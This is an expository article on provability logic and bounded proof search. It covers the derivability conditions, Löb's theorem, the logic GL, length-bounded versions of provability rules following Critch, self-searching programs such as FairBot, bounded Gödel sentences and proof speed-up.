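# Bounded proof search and provability logic: what a program can prove about its own code when proofs have a length limit

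## Proofs, provability and programs that search for proofs

Provability logic is the branch of mathematical logic that studies what a formal theory, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, can prove about its own proofs. It usually sets no limit on proof length, but a computer program that searches for proofs has to stop at some point. The study of bounded proof search concerns which statements still have a proof within a given length limit.

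The theory of idealised agents combines the two subjects. These agents are programs that choose an output by trying to prove things about programs, including themselves. Some of this work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced an introduction to the subject by Patrick LaVictoire in *New report* (2015). *New report* explains that a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 keeps appearing in this work because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about.

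The results on which all of this builds date from between 1931 and 1976. None of them mentions the length of a proof.

### Theories, proofs and code numbers

A formal theory consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms in that language and some rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that an algorithm be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A program can therefore check a proof line by line and accept or reject it.

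T is a fixed theory, usually Peano Arithmetic (PA) or an extension of it. PA has a few axioms about zero, the successor operation ("+1"), addition and multiplication, plus the induction axioms. By induction, if a formula holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Each formula has its own induction axiom, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can easily check whether a given formula is one of them.

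The length of a proof is the number of symbols needed to write it out. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that counting lines would be misleading, because a three-line proof could have a first line too long to fit on any physical computer. The notation ⊢ φ means that T has a proof of the sentence φ, and ⊢_k φ means that T has a proof of φ of at most k symbols.

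PA's language has terms for numbers but none for formulas or proofs, so Gödel assigned a code number to every symbol, formula and finite sequence of formulas, using a rule that a machine can run in both directions. A text file is similar, since its bits can be read as one long binary number. The expression ⌜φ⌝ stands for the code number of φ.

Coding is useful because PA can represent every computable function. For any computable function f there is a formula Γ(x, y) such that, for each number n, PA proves that f(n) and nothing else satisfies Γ(n, y). Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, describes this as PA being Turing complete, meaning that it can express any computation, and argues that the incompleteness theorems are primarily about computation and only secondarily about arithmetic. That reading is convenient for a subject concerned with programs. As a consequence,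 whenever a computation halts with a certain result, T proves that it does, because a proof can set out the computation step by step. This fact will come up constantly.

Checking a proof is a computation, so the language of T contains a formula Proof(m, n) that holds exactly when m is the code of a proof of the formula with code n. The sentence □φ abbreviates "there is a number m such that Proof(m, ⌜φ⌝)". Its bounded version □_k φ also requires that the proof with code m have at most k symbols.

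□φ and ⊢ φ are easy to confuse, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, distinguishes them. ⊢ φ is a claim, made from outside T, that T has a proof of φ. The sentence □φ is a (very long) sentence of arithmetic, so it can occur within a proof in T, for instance as the premise of an implication. □φ is true exactly when ⊢ φ holds. But whether □φ is true is a separate question from whether T proves □φ, and most of what follows depends on this distinction.

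### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

Löb isolated three facts about □, now known as the derivability conditions, that do nearly all the work:

- Necessitation: if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ.
- Distribution: ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- Internal necessitation: ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Textbooks tend to number the derivability conditions instead of naming them, but the order varies. Distribution is second in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Provability Logic* and third in its entry on Gödel's theorems, so names are less ambiguous.

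Necessitation holds because a proof of φ has a specific code number, and checking that this number codes a proof of φ is a computation that halts. T proves the outcome of every such computation. Distribution holds because appending a proof of φ to a proof of φ → ψ, then adding one line of modus ponens (the rule that yields ψ from φ → ψ and φ), gives a proof of ψ, and T can prove that this always works. Internal necessitation takes the most work to verify, because the argument for necessitation must be carried out inside T itself.

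The principle □φ → φ, called reflection, means that if φ has a proof, then φ is true. Anyone who trusts T believes every instance of it, but it is not on the list because self-reference prevents T from proving it in general.

### Sentences and programs that refer to themselves

The diagonal lemma states that for every formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝). This means ψ is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code number has the property F expresses.

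Critch proves a version with extra parameters, but the construction is short without them. Let e be the function that takes the code of a formula θ(x) and returns the code of θ(⌜θ⌝), the sentence obtained by substituting θ's own code for x. This function is computable, so T can represent it. Let β(x) be the formula F(e(x)), and let ψ be β(⌜β⌝). By definition, ψ is F(e(⌜β⌝)), and e(⌜β⌝) is the code of β(⌜β⌝), which is ψ. So T proves that ψ holds if and only if F(⌜ψ⌝) does.

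The trick also works in English. *Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem* has an example that substitutes a phrase into itself. The philosopher W. V. Quine came up with a shorter, similar example, which goes roughly as follows.

> "Preceded by its own quotation, has property P", preceded by its own quotation, has property P.

The sentence attributes P to a certain string of words, and assembling that string produces the sentence itself. It does not contain the words "this sentence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading too much into such glosses in the formal case, because the lemma gives only an equivalence in truth value that T can prove, not sameness of meaning.

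Programs can do the same, and programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine. Here is one in Python:

```
t = 't = %r\nprint(t %% t)'
print(t % t)
```

The variable `t` holds a template of the whole program with a gap in it (the `%r`). The expression `t % t` fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, which produces the full two-line text of the program. There is no infinite regress, because the program contains the template and computes the rest instead of containing a complete copy of itself. The template corresponds to β in the diagonal lemma, and filling the gap corresponds to the function e.

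A programmer can replace the print instruction with any others and make the same change in the template. The resulting program holds its own source code as data, so it can count the characters in that code, run it, or search for proofs about it.

### Gödel's two theorems

The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "no number codes a proof of the sentence with code x", gives a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of T, such that ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

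If T proved G, it would also prove □G by necessitation and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would contradict itself. T therefore does not prove G if it is free of contradictions. If T proved ¬G, it would also prove □G, the claim that a search for a proof of G eventually succeeds. That claim is false if T is free of contradictions, because no such proof exists. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that if T is free of contradictions and proves no false claims that a search succeeds, it proves neither G nor ¬G. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a slightly different sentence that T neither proves nor disproves as long as T is free of contradictions. G is true if T is free of contradictions, because T then has no proof of G, and G is equivalent to the claim that T has none.

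The sentence ¬□(0 = 1), abbreviated Con(T), expresses that T has no proof of a contradiction. By the second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove Con(T) if T is consistent. The argument that a consistent T does not prove G is elementary enough to formalise inside T, which yields ⊢ Con(T) → ¬□G and hence ⊢ Con(T) → G. A proof of Con(T) would therefore give a proof of G, which a consistent T does not have.

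This depends on how one formalizes "T has a proof". Rosser's sentence uses a modified definition of provability, under which a proof of φ counts only if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. If T is consistent, this definition gives exactly the same theorems as the usual one, but T can prove its own consistency when consistency is defined this way. The derivability conditions exclude such definitions.

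### Consistency and two kinds of soundness

Three different assumptions about T will recur, and it pays to have exact definitions.

T is consistent if it proves no contradiction. It is Σ1-sound if everything it proves of the form "this computation halts with this result" is true. Σ1 sentences assert that some number passes a mechanical test. Some texts, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call Σ1-soundness 1-consistency. T is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness implies Σ1-soundness, which implies consistency because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including false ones about computations.

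The converse implications fail, and the standard example comes from the second incompleteness theorem. Let U be the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), which is Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. Assume that PA is consistent. If U were inconsistent, PA would refute the added axiom and so prove Con(PA), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. So U is consistent, but it is unsound because its added axiom is false. The false axiom is about a computation, so U proves that a program which tries every PA-proof until it finds one of 0 = 1 will eventually halt, although that program runs forever.

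U proves that some number is the code of a PA-proof of 0 = 1, but for each particular number m it also proves that m is *not* such a code, because checking m is a finite computation. This is not a contradiction, since each proof is finite and no single proof rules out every number. Gödel called theories without this defect ω-consistent. ω-consistency is still weaker than soundness. Adding to PA the false axiom that PA is not ω-consistent gives a theory that is ω-consistent, and therefore Σ1-sound, but not sound.

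A program that relied on U would never find a contradiction, but it might find a proof that another program halts and then wait forever for the result.

### Löb's theorem

The Gödel sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability, ⊢ H ↔ □H, is provable. The answer is not obvious, because H is true if it has a proof and false if it has none, and both possibilities look coherent. Löb showed that T proves H, which follows from a much more general result.

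Löb's theorem: if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

T proves an instance of reflection, □φ → φ, only when it also proves φ. To prove this, assume ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ.

1. ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by necessitation from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by distribution, used twice on line 2.
4. ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by internal necessitation.
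5. ⊢ □ψ → □φ, by propositional logic from lines 3 and 4.
6. ⊢ □ψ → φ, from line 5 and the assumption ⊢ □φ → φ.
7. ⊢ ψ, from line 6 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
8. ⊢ □ψ, by necessitation from line 7.
9. ⊢ φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The assumption is used only at line 6. The lines before it show, for any φ, that a proof of ψ would lead to a proof of φ. Lines 2, 4 and 8 go from a proof to a proof *about* that proof, and the theorem does not account for the number of symbols this requires.

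Critch uses the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, to illustrate how strange the result is. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If T could prove the seemingly harmless statement "if T proves the Riemann Hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", then by Löb's theorem T would also prove the hypothesis itself, and T would be unsound.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is "0 = 1". Reflection for this φ is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. T refutes 0 = 1, and for any sentence A, "if A, then something false" means "not A", so the implication is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). By Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), then T proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore does not prove its own consistency.

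The nine lines also go through inside T. The outcome is the formalised version of Löb's theorem, ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

### The logic GL

None of the reasoning about □ in that proof looked inside the sentences φ and ψ. This suggests dropping the arithmetic altogether and treating □ as a symbol with rules of its own. The resulting system is called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of propositional letters, the usual connectives, the symbol ⊥ for a contradiction, and □. Its axioms are all the propositional tautologies together with

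- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and
- □(□A → A) → □A.

Its rules are modus ponens and the rule that leads from a theorem A to □A. Internal necessitation, □A → □□A, need not be an axiom, because it follows from the Löb axiom with A ∧ □A substituted for A. Adding reflection would make the logic inconsistent, because □⊥ → ⊥ would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), then □⊥ by the Löb axiom, then ⊥.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves every general principle of provability that PA can prove. A formula A becomes a sentence of arithmetic when we replace each letter with an arithmetical sentence and read □ as provability in PA. Solovay's theorem states that GL proves A if and only if PA proves every sentence obtained from A this way. The forward direction is easy, since PA satisfies the derivability conditions and the formalised version of Löb's theorem. For the converse, if GL does not prove A, then A fails at the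 root of some finite tree of "possible worlds". In such a tree, □B holds at a world if B holds at every world above it. Solovay found a way to imitate any such tree with arithmetical sentences, and PA does not prove the version of A that these sentences yield.

An algorithm can decide which formulas GL proves, although none can decide which sentences PA proves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deciding GL takes only polynomial memory in the length of the formula. The theorem therefore lets an algorithm answer questions about unbounded provability that can be written in GL's small language.

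Provability logic also covers self-referential sentences. In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that if every p in A(p) is within the scope of a □, the equivalence p ↔ A(p) has a solution that does not contain p. The solution is unique up to provable equivalence, and algorithms can compute it. For the Gödel sentence, p ↔ ¬□p, the solution is ¬□⊥, so the Gödel sentence is equivalent to the consistency statement. For Henkin's sentence, p ↔ □p, the solution is "true".

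GL is the provability logic of many theories besides PA, including every Σ1-sound extension of PA with a reasonable list of axioms. The theory U from above shows why Σ1-soundness is needed. U proves its own inconsistency, which has the form □⊥, but GL does not prove □⊥.

### A program that searches for a proof about itself

The following program uses the quine construction to obtain its own source code, writes a sentence about its own output, and tries every possible proof up to a length limit k.

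```
program SelfSearch_k:
    me  := own source code, with the value of k filled in
    φ_k := the sentence "program me halts with output 1"
    for each string s of at most k symbols, shortest first:
        if s is a proof of φ_k in T:
            output 1 and halt
    output 0 and halt
```

SelfSearch_k always halts in principle, but the search can take too long to finish in practice. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and k = 100, there are about 10^170 strings to try. The model limits the length of proofs but not the running time.

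The program outputs 1 exactly if T has a proof of φ_k of at most k symbols. T can prove this from the code, so ⊢ φ_k ↔ □_k φ_k, which makes φ_k a version of Henkin's sentence with a length limit. As before, both outputs seem coherent, since 1 would mean that the program found a proof with a true conclusion and 0 would mean that there was no proof that short. Many people will guess 0 because they see nothing in the code that starts the process.

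Suppose SelfSearch has no length limit and tries strings of every length, running forever if it finds no proof. Let φ be the sentence that it halts with output 1. T proves □φ → φ, because if a proof of φ exists, the search must reach it. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves φ, so SelfSearch finds a proof and outputs 1. The argument doesn't assume that T is sound or consistent.

With the limit, the same reasoning fails in two places. First, inspecting the code gives a proof in T of □_k φ_k → φ_k, but this covers only proofs of φ_k with at most k symbols, and Löb's theorem requires the implication for proofs of any length. Second, even if the theorem applied, it would only show that φ_k has a proof of some length, and SelfSearch_k can find only proofs of at most k symbols.

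For small k the output is 0, because φ_k contains the program's source code and may take more than k symbols to write down. For large k the output depends on a bounded version of Löb's theorem, and therefore on how many symbols the nine-line proof contains. The same is true of FairBot_k, a program that cooperates with another program if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate with it.

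## How the rules of provability logic change when proofs have a length limit

For a fixed k, there are only finitely many strings of at most k symbols. A program can check whether any of them is a proof of φ, so □_k φ describes the result of a computation that halts. T proves the result of every such computation, so ⊢ □_k φ if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, and ⊢ ¬□_k φ otherwise.

Without the limit, T can prove that a proof search succeeds, but a consistent T cannot prove that one fails, since it does not prove ¬□φ for any φ. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so if some sentence has no proof in T, then T is consistent. T proves this implication, so a proof of ¬□φ in T would yield a proof of Con(T), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

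### Reflection, one limit at a time

Because T settles □_k φ either way, it proves every instance of bounded reflection, □_k φ → φ. There are two cases:

- If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, T proves φ, and □_k φ → φ follows because its conclusion holds.
- If φ has no such proof, T proves ¬□_k φ, and □_k φ → φ follows because its premise fails.

This works for every φ, including false ones, and does not assume that T is consistent or sound. When φ is "0 = 1", the instance amounts to Con_T(k), the statement that no proof in T of at most k symbols derives a contradiction. So T proves Con_T(1), Con_T(2) and so on, but if T is consistent, it does not prove the full consistency statement Con(T).

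By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ. Replacing □ with □_k gives the rule "if ⊢ □_k φ → φ, then ⊢ φ". This rule is not a valid bounded version of the theorem, because T proves □_k φ → φ for every sentence φ, so the rule would make T prove every sentence.

If φ does not mention k, T can prove □_k φ → φ separately for each k, but it can prove the single statement "for all k, □_k φ → φ" only if it proves φ. The single statement is equivalent to □φ → φ, since φ has a proof exactly if it has a proof of some length, so Löb's theorem applies.

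T even proves that all these separate proofs exist, because PA can formalise the two cases, which gives ⊢ ∀k □(□_k φ → φ). *A Small Reflection Principle for Bounded Arithmetic* (Verbrugge and Visser, 1994) proves a version of this for bounded arithmetic, a family of theories much weaker than PA in which induction covers only formulas whose quantifiers have explicit bounds. This version limits the proof's code number instead of its length, but with efficient coding the number of digits in the code is roughly proportional to the length.

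Such a weak theory may be unable to formalise the second case, because that requires checking exponentially many strings. Verbrugge and Visser instead use the fact that a proof with a small code contains only short formulas. For each length, some formula of arithmetic defines truth for formulas up to that length, although no formula defines truth for all sentences. The theory can use this formula to show that the axioms in the proof are true and that the rules preserve truth, so the last line, φ, is true. This also gives much shorter proofs of the individual instances than checking every string.

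T can always prove that a failed search failed, but the proof may be longer than the search's limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If T is sound, the search must fail, because finding a proof would make the program cooperate, and T would have proved a false statement. The program therefore defects, and T can prove this by going through the whole search. That proof must have more than k symbols, or the program would have found it.

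### What each rule costs

The rules from the previous section carry over once they include proof length. The table gives them in the form Critch uses, with one addition for general theorems. Here c and C are constants, ℰ is the proof expansion function, and lg n is roughly the number of binary digits of n.

| Rule | Without lengths | With lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | □(p → q) → (□p → □q) | □_a(p → q) → (□_b p → □_{a+b+c} q) |
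| Instantiation | if ⊢ ∀n φ(n), then ⊢ ∀n □φ(n) | if ⊢_N ∀n φ(n), then ⊢ ∀n □_{C+2N+lg n} φ(n) |
| Necessitation | if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ | if ⊢_k φ, then ⊢_{ℰ(k)} □_k φ |
| Internal necessitation | □φ → □□φ | □_k φ → □_{ℰ(k)} □_k φ |

Distribution combines a proof of p → q with a proof of p to give a proof of q. If the first proof has a symbols and the second has b, the proof of q has a + b + c symbols, where c is the length of the modus ponens step that joins them. The length c is the same for all p and q because the proof system allows abbreviations, so this step can refer to a long sentence by a short name.

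Instantiation turns a general theorem into a statement about one number n. The proof of the general theorem takes N symbols, introducing a short name for φ takes at most about N more, and writing n in binary takes lg n. Since N does not depend on n, the length of the resulting proof grows only with the logarithm of n. Writing 10^100 takes 333 binary digits, so one general theorem yields fairly short proofs about enormous length limits.

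The two forms of necessitation lengthen proofs the most, because proving □_k φ in T requires writing out the code of a proof of φ and then verifying it line by line. Critch defines ℰ as any computable function large enough for both rows to hold, and expects it can be linear in practice. An efficient code is only a constant factor longer than the text it encodes, and if each line records which earlier lines it uses, checking a modus ponens step only requires comparing strings. Without such references, the checker may have to search all the earlier lines at every step, and its running time could become quadratic.

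This is an estimate of how long the checker runs, and a proof in T that describes the run could be longer. A theorem of Samuel Buss that Verbrugge and Visser rely on gives a weaker but proven bound. It implies that if a number codes a proof of φ, this fact has a proof whose length is polynomial in the number of digits of the code. A polynomial ℰ is still small enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem that Critch derives from these rules.

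Distribution and internal necessitation both fail if every box has the same limit. Distribution fails because combining two proofs of k symbols gives a proof longer than k symbols. Internal necessitation fails when φ is an axiom k symbols long. In that case φ is its own one-line proof, so □_k φ is true. But the sentence □_k φ contains both a code for φ and the formula that checks proofs, so it is longer than k symbols and no proof of it can fit within k.

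### A derivation with numbers

Suppose that c = 20, C = 10 and ℰ(n) = 10n. These values are invented, and a real proof system would have larger constants. Suppose also that T has a 150-symbol proof that p(n) → q(n) holds for every n, and a 650-symbol proof of p(1,000,000).

1. Instantiation gives p(1,000,000) → q(1,000,000). A million has 20 binary digits, so the proof takes at most 10 + 2 × 150 + 20 = 330 symbols.
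2. Modus ponens gives q(1,000,000), and the proof takes at most 330 + 650 + 20 = 1,000 symbols.
3. Necessitation gives □_1000 q(1,000,000), and the proof takes at most ℰ(1,000) = 10,000 symbols.

A program with a limit of 1,000 that searches for a proof of q(1,000,000) will find one. Suppose a second program, also with a limit of 1,000, searches for a proof that the first search succeeds. The derivation above is ten times too long for it. A shorter proof might exist, but the rules do not guarantee one. To guarantee success, the second program needs a limit of about 10,000, and a third program that searches for a proof that the second search succeeds needs about 100,000.

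In GL, □q implies □□q and □□□q, regardless of proof length. When lengths are tracked, each additional box multiplies the required proof length by ten in this example. A program that reasons about programs that reason about programs can therefore exceed its length limit even though every step it needs is valid.

### Why the measure of length matters

The argument that T settles □_k φ depends on measuring proof length in symbols rather than lines. A line can be any length, so there are infinitely many proofs of at most k lines, and a program cannot check them all.

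The way T writes numbers matters even more. PA usually writes 5 as SSSSS0, where S stands for "+1", so the numeral for a million has more than a million symbols. With such unary numerals, the first step of the derivation above would have taken over a million symbols instead of 330. SelfSearch_k, the program from the previous section that looks for a proof that it outputs 1, would output 0 however large its limit. Its source code contains k, and so does the sentence φ_k about that code. In unary, φ_k would be longer than k symbols for every k, so no proof of it would fit within the limit. In binary, k takes only about lg k symbols, which leaves nearly all of the limit for the proof.

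Binary numerals also shorten the reasoning. Suppose T has proved that a property holds of 0, and that whenever it holds of n, it holds of n + 1 and of 2n. Proving that it holds of a million takes a million steps if the proof only adds 1, but at most about 40 if it also doubles, because each binary digit needs at most two steps.

Critch allows abbreviations partly because real theorem provers use them to save memory and partly because they make proof lengths easier to analyse. If A₁ abbreviates A₀ ∧ A₀, A₂ abbreviates A₁ ∧ A₁, and so on, then after n short definitions Aₙ stands for a formula with 2ⁿ copies of A₀. Without abbreviations, even the modus ponens step takes more characters, because its last line has to contain all of q.

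Most of these choices change the constants, and therefore how large k must be before a given argument fits. Unary numerals are a more serious problem because writing k takes about k symbols instead of about lg k, and increasing the limit does not help if the number of symbols needed grows just as fast.

### Logics that compare proofs

Logicians used modal logic to study the sizes of proofs well before anyone applied this work to agents. They mostly compared the sizes of two proofs rather than comparing one proof's size with a fixed limit.

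Logicians call comparing proofs by their codes witness comparison, because the code of a proof is a witness that the proof exists. The idea goes back to Rosser's version of the first incompleteness theorem. In the notation of *Certified Σ1-sentences* (2023), □A ≼ □B means that A has a proof with some code x and no number smaller than x codes a proof of B. The strict version, □A ≺ □B, also requires that x not code a proof of B. If longer strings always have larger codes, the proof with the smallest code is also a shortest proof.

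Berarducci and Verbrugge (1993) point out in *On the provability logic of bounded arithmetic* that □A ≺ □B can be written with bounded boxes. It holds exactly if, for some x, A has a proof with code at most x and B does not.

Rosser's sentence ρ satisfies ⊢ ρ ↔ (□¬ρ ≼ □ρ). Suppose that T is consistent and proves ρ, and let m be the code of a proof. Then no number up to m codes a proof of ¬ρ, and T can prove this because there are only finitely many numbers to check. So T proves that □¬ρ ≼ □ρ is false, and therefore proves ¬ρ, which contradicts consistency. Suppose instead that T proves ¬ρ by a proof with code m. Then no number below m codes a proof of ρ, and T can prove this too. So T proves □¬ρ ≼ □ρ and therefore ρ, which again contradicts consistency. The argument needs only consistency because T can prove that these bounded searches fail.

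*Turing jumps through provability* (2015) observes that Rosser's argument works under every reasonable coding of proofs, even though changing the coding can reverse the order of any two proofs.

Other facts about Rosser sentences do depend on such details. In 1979 David Guaspari and Robert Solovay introduced a modal logic, R, which adds the comparisons ≼ and ≺ to GL. They also asked whether all Rosser sentences of a theory are provably equivalent, as all its Gödel sentences are. They found that the answer depends on how one constructs the proof predicate, according to *Extensional Independence* (2025). *Some observations on the FGH theorem* (2021) mentions a later logic, GR, which Volodya Shavrukov developed with one box for ordinary provability and another for Rosser provability. The rules for Rosser provability by itself also vary. According to *Rosser provability and normal modal logics*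 (2018), some versions have a normal modal logic, which requires distribution among other things, and other versions do not have one.

Witness comparison gives the order of two proofs but not the distance between them. *Much Shorter Proofs* (de Jongh and Montagna, 1989) and *Much shorter proofs* (Carbone and Montagna, 1990) studied a version that requires a minimum distance. For an increasing computable function g, □A ≺_g □B means that A has a proof with some code x and B has no proof with a code up to g(x). If g grows fast, this means that A has a much shorter proof than B.

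They started from a theorem that Rohit Parikh published in 1971. For every primitive recursive function g, including exponentials, towers of exponentials and much faster-growing functions, there is a sentence p that PA proves and for which □□p ≺_g □p. This means PA has a far shorter proof that p is provable than it has of p itself. The theorem's proof uses a sentence p that is equivalent to □□p ≺_g □p, and every such sentence is provable. According to Carbone and Montagna, de Jongh and Montagna generalised this by characterising the pairs of modal formulas B(p) and C(p) for which every sentence equivalent to □B(p) ≺_g □C(p) is provable. The 1990 paper continues this work in a logic with two modal operators.

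Necessitation, the step from a proof of p to a proof of □p, increases proof size at most polynomially. The reverse step is also valid if T is Σ1-sound, since a proof of □p then guarantees that p has a proof. But by Parikh's theorem, no primitive recursive function bounds the size of that proof in terms of the size of the proof of □p. A program that finds a short proof of □p may therefore be unable to find a proof of p within its limit.

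### A theory that struggles with long searches

Berarducci and Verbrugge put no length limit on proofs and instead weaken the theory. They ask whether GL is still the exact logic of provability in bounded arithmetic. Everything GL proves holds there, provided the coding is efficient and numerals are binary. The open question was whether bounded arithmetic also satisfies provability principles that GL does not prove.

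Solovay's proof for PA uses arithmetical sentences to imitate finite trees of possible worlds. It relies on PA proving that if a search succeeds, then the claim that it succeeds is provable. Nobody knew whether bounded arithmetic proves this. If it does, its provability logic is GL, but then NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Roughly, NP = co-NP would mean that if a short certificate can confirm that a search through exponentially many candidates succeeded, a short certificate can also confirm that such a search failed.

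The same difficulty arises with witness comparison. To prove □A ≺ □B, a theory must verify one proof of A and show that no smaller number codes a proof of B. Verbrugge and Visser prove that if NP and co-NP differ, bounded arithmetic does not prove the general principle that true comparisons of this kind are provable.

Bounded reflection sometimes avoids the problem. A principle due to Vítězslav Švejdar states that if A is provable, then T proves (□B ≼ □A) → B. This holds because if A has a proof with code x, any proof of B that comes no later also has a code of at most x, and T proves reflection for proofs up to x. Berarducci and Verbrugge used this principle, among other tools, to imitate every finite tree in which each branching point except the root has at most one immediate successor that is not a leaf. Their result rules out many candidates for extra principles, but Verbrugge and Visser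 still described the question as open in 1994.

Neither these systems nor Critch's rules form a complete "GL with lengths", an axiom system that yields exactly the valid principles about boxes with numerical limits. Critch's rules are enough to prove the theorem he needs, and he conjectures that many more consequences of Löb's theorem, "perhaps all the theorems of Gödel–Löb provability logic", have analogues for limited resources.

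If such a logic exists, it will probably be less uniform than GL. Solovay's theorem gives the same logic for a wide range of theories and does not depend on how proofs are written. But the validity of □_a(p → q) → (□_b p → □_{a+b+20} q) depends on whether 20 symbols are enough for a modus ponens step in the chosen proof system. A general logic would have to leave c, C and ℰ unspecified, or describe only what happens when the limits are large.

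## True statements that have no short proof

The rules for bounded proofs guarantee that T has a proof of a certain length, but they don't rule out a shorter one. Showing that a provable statement has no short proof requires a different argument. The simplest such argument adds a length limit to the Gödel sentence.

### The bounded Gödel sentence

The Gödel sentence G is equivalent to the claim that T has no proof of G. Applying the diagonal lemma to the bounded claim gives, for each k, a sentence G_k such that

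⊢ G_k ↔ ¬□_k G_k.

In English, G_k amounts to "I have no proof in T of at most k symbols". Assume that T is consistent.

1. Suppose that T has a proof of G_k of at most k symbols. Then □_k G_k is true, and T proves it, because checking a proof is a computation that halts.
2. From G_k and the equivalence, T also proves ¬□_k G_k. That would make T inconsistent, so T has no such proof.
3. G_k is equivalent to the claim that T has no such proof, so G_k is true.
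4. By checking every string of at most k symbols, T proves ¬□_k G_k and therefore G_k.

So T proves G_k, but every proof has more than k symbols.

Lines 1 to 3 are Gödel's argument with a length limit added. Line 4 has no counterpart for G, because there would be infinitely many strings to check. The argument assumes that T is consistent, but not that it is sound. An inconsistent T also proves G_k, and if it does so in fewer than k symbols, G_k is false.

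Let k be 10^100. The part of G_k that describes proof checking is the same for every k, so only the numeral grows, to 333 binary digits. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, writes such numerals in the ordinary language of arithmetic as nested sums, a₀ + 2·(a₁ + 2·(a₂ + …)), which takes a few symbols per digit. The numeral therefore adds at most a few thousand symbols to the sentence, while the shortest proof has more than 10^100 symbols. Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, discuss the same sentence for PA and put the number of particles of ordinary matter in the universe at roughly 10^80, so writing the proof with one symbol on each particle would take about 10^20 such universes.

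### Checking every string is not the shortest proof

The proof of G_k described in line 4 is extremely long because it deals separately with every string of at most 10^100 symbols. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the number of such strings has about 1.7 × 10^100 decimal digits. *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (Joosten, 2006) describes the same kind of string-by-string list as a way to prove Con_T(k), the statement that no T-proof of at most k symbols proves a contradiction.

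T has a much shorter proof of G_k. If G_k had a proof of at most k symbols, lines 1 and 2 would turn it into a proof of a contradiction. That proof would have at most m symbols, where m is a polynomial in k. So T can derive G_k quickly from Con_T(m). PA and many other theories prove Con_T(m) in length polynomial in m, by reasoning about the truth of short formulas instead of listing strings. The shortest proof of G_k therefore has more than k symbols and at most some polynomial in k.

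If that polynomial were k³, a program with a limit of 10^300 would find a proof of G_k for k = 10^100. The larger limit has its own bounded Gödel sentence, and the program would find no proof of that one.

### How a new axiom shortens proofs

The argument in lines 1 to 3 is easy for every k, but it assumes that T is consistent, so T cannot use it as a short proof of G_k. T does prove the general theorem "if Con(T), then G_k for every k". If we add Con(T) as an axiom, T + Con(T) proves "for every k, G_k", and each particular case follows by substituting a numeral for k.

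Suppose the general statement has a proof of 5,000 symbols in T + Con(T), and take the constant C = 10 from the earlier invented example. The instantiation rule then gives G_k a proof of at most 10 + 2 × 5,000 + 333 = 10,343 symbols when k = 10^100. When k = 10^200, the bound is 10,675. Squaring the limit k adds 332 symbols to the bound in T + Con(T), while the shortest proof in T goes from more than 10^100 symbols to more than 10^200.

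The gap can be much larger if k is f(n) for a fast-growing computable function f, as long as T proves that f has a value for every n. Pudlak shows that the shortest proofs of Con_T(f(n)) in T have at least f(n)^δ symbols for some fixed δ > 0, but in T + Con(T) the length grows only with the logarithm of n. If f(n) is a tower of n twos (2, 2², 2^(2²) and so on), f(5) is 2^65536, which has almost 20,000 decimal digits.

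Logicians call this effect speed-up, and Gödel announced the first theorem about it in 1936. He compared first-order arithmetic (PA) with second-order arithmetic, which can also quantify over sets of numbers, and so on through higher orders. He claimed that each order proves some theorems of the order below with proofs so much shorter that no computable function bounds the difference. As Buss (2021) recounts in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Gödel measured length in steps and never gave a proof. In 1952, Andrzej Mostowski proved the version that measures length in symbols. The sentences above show why to expect this speed-up, since second-order arithmetic proves Con(PA).

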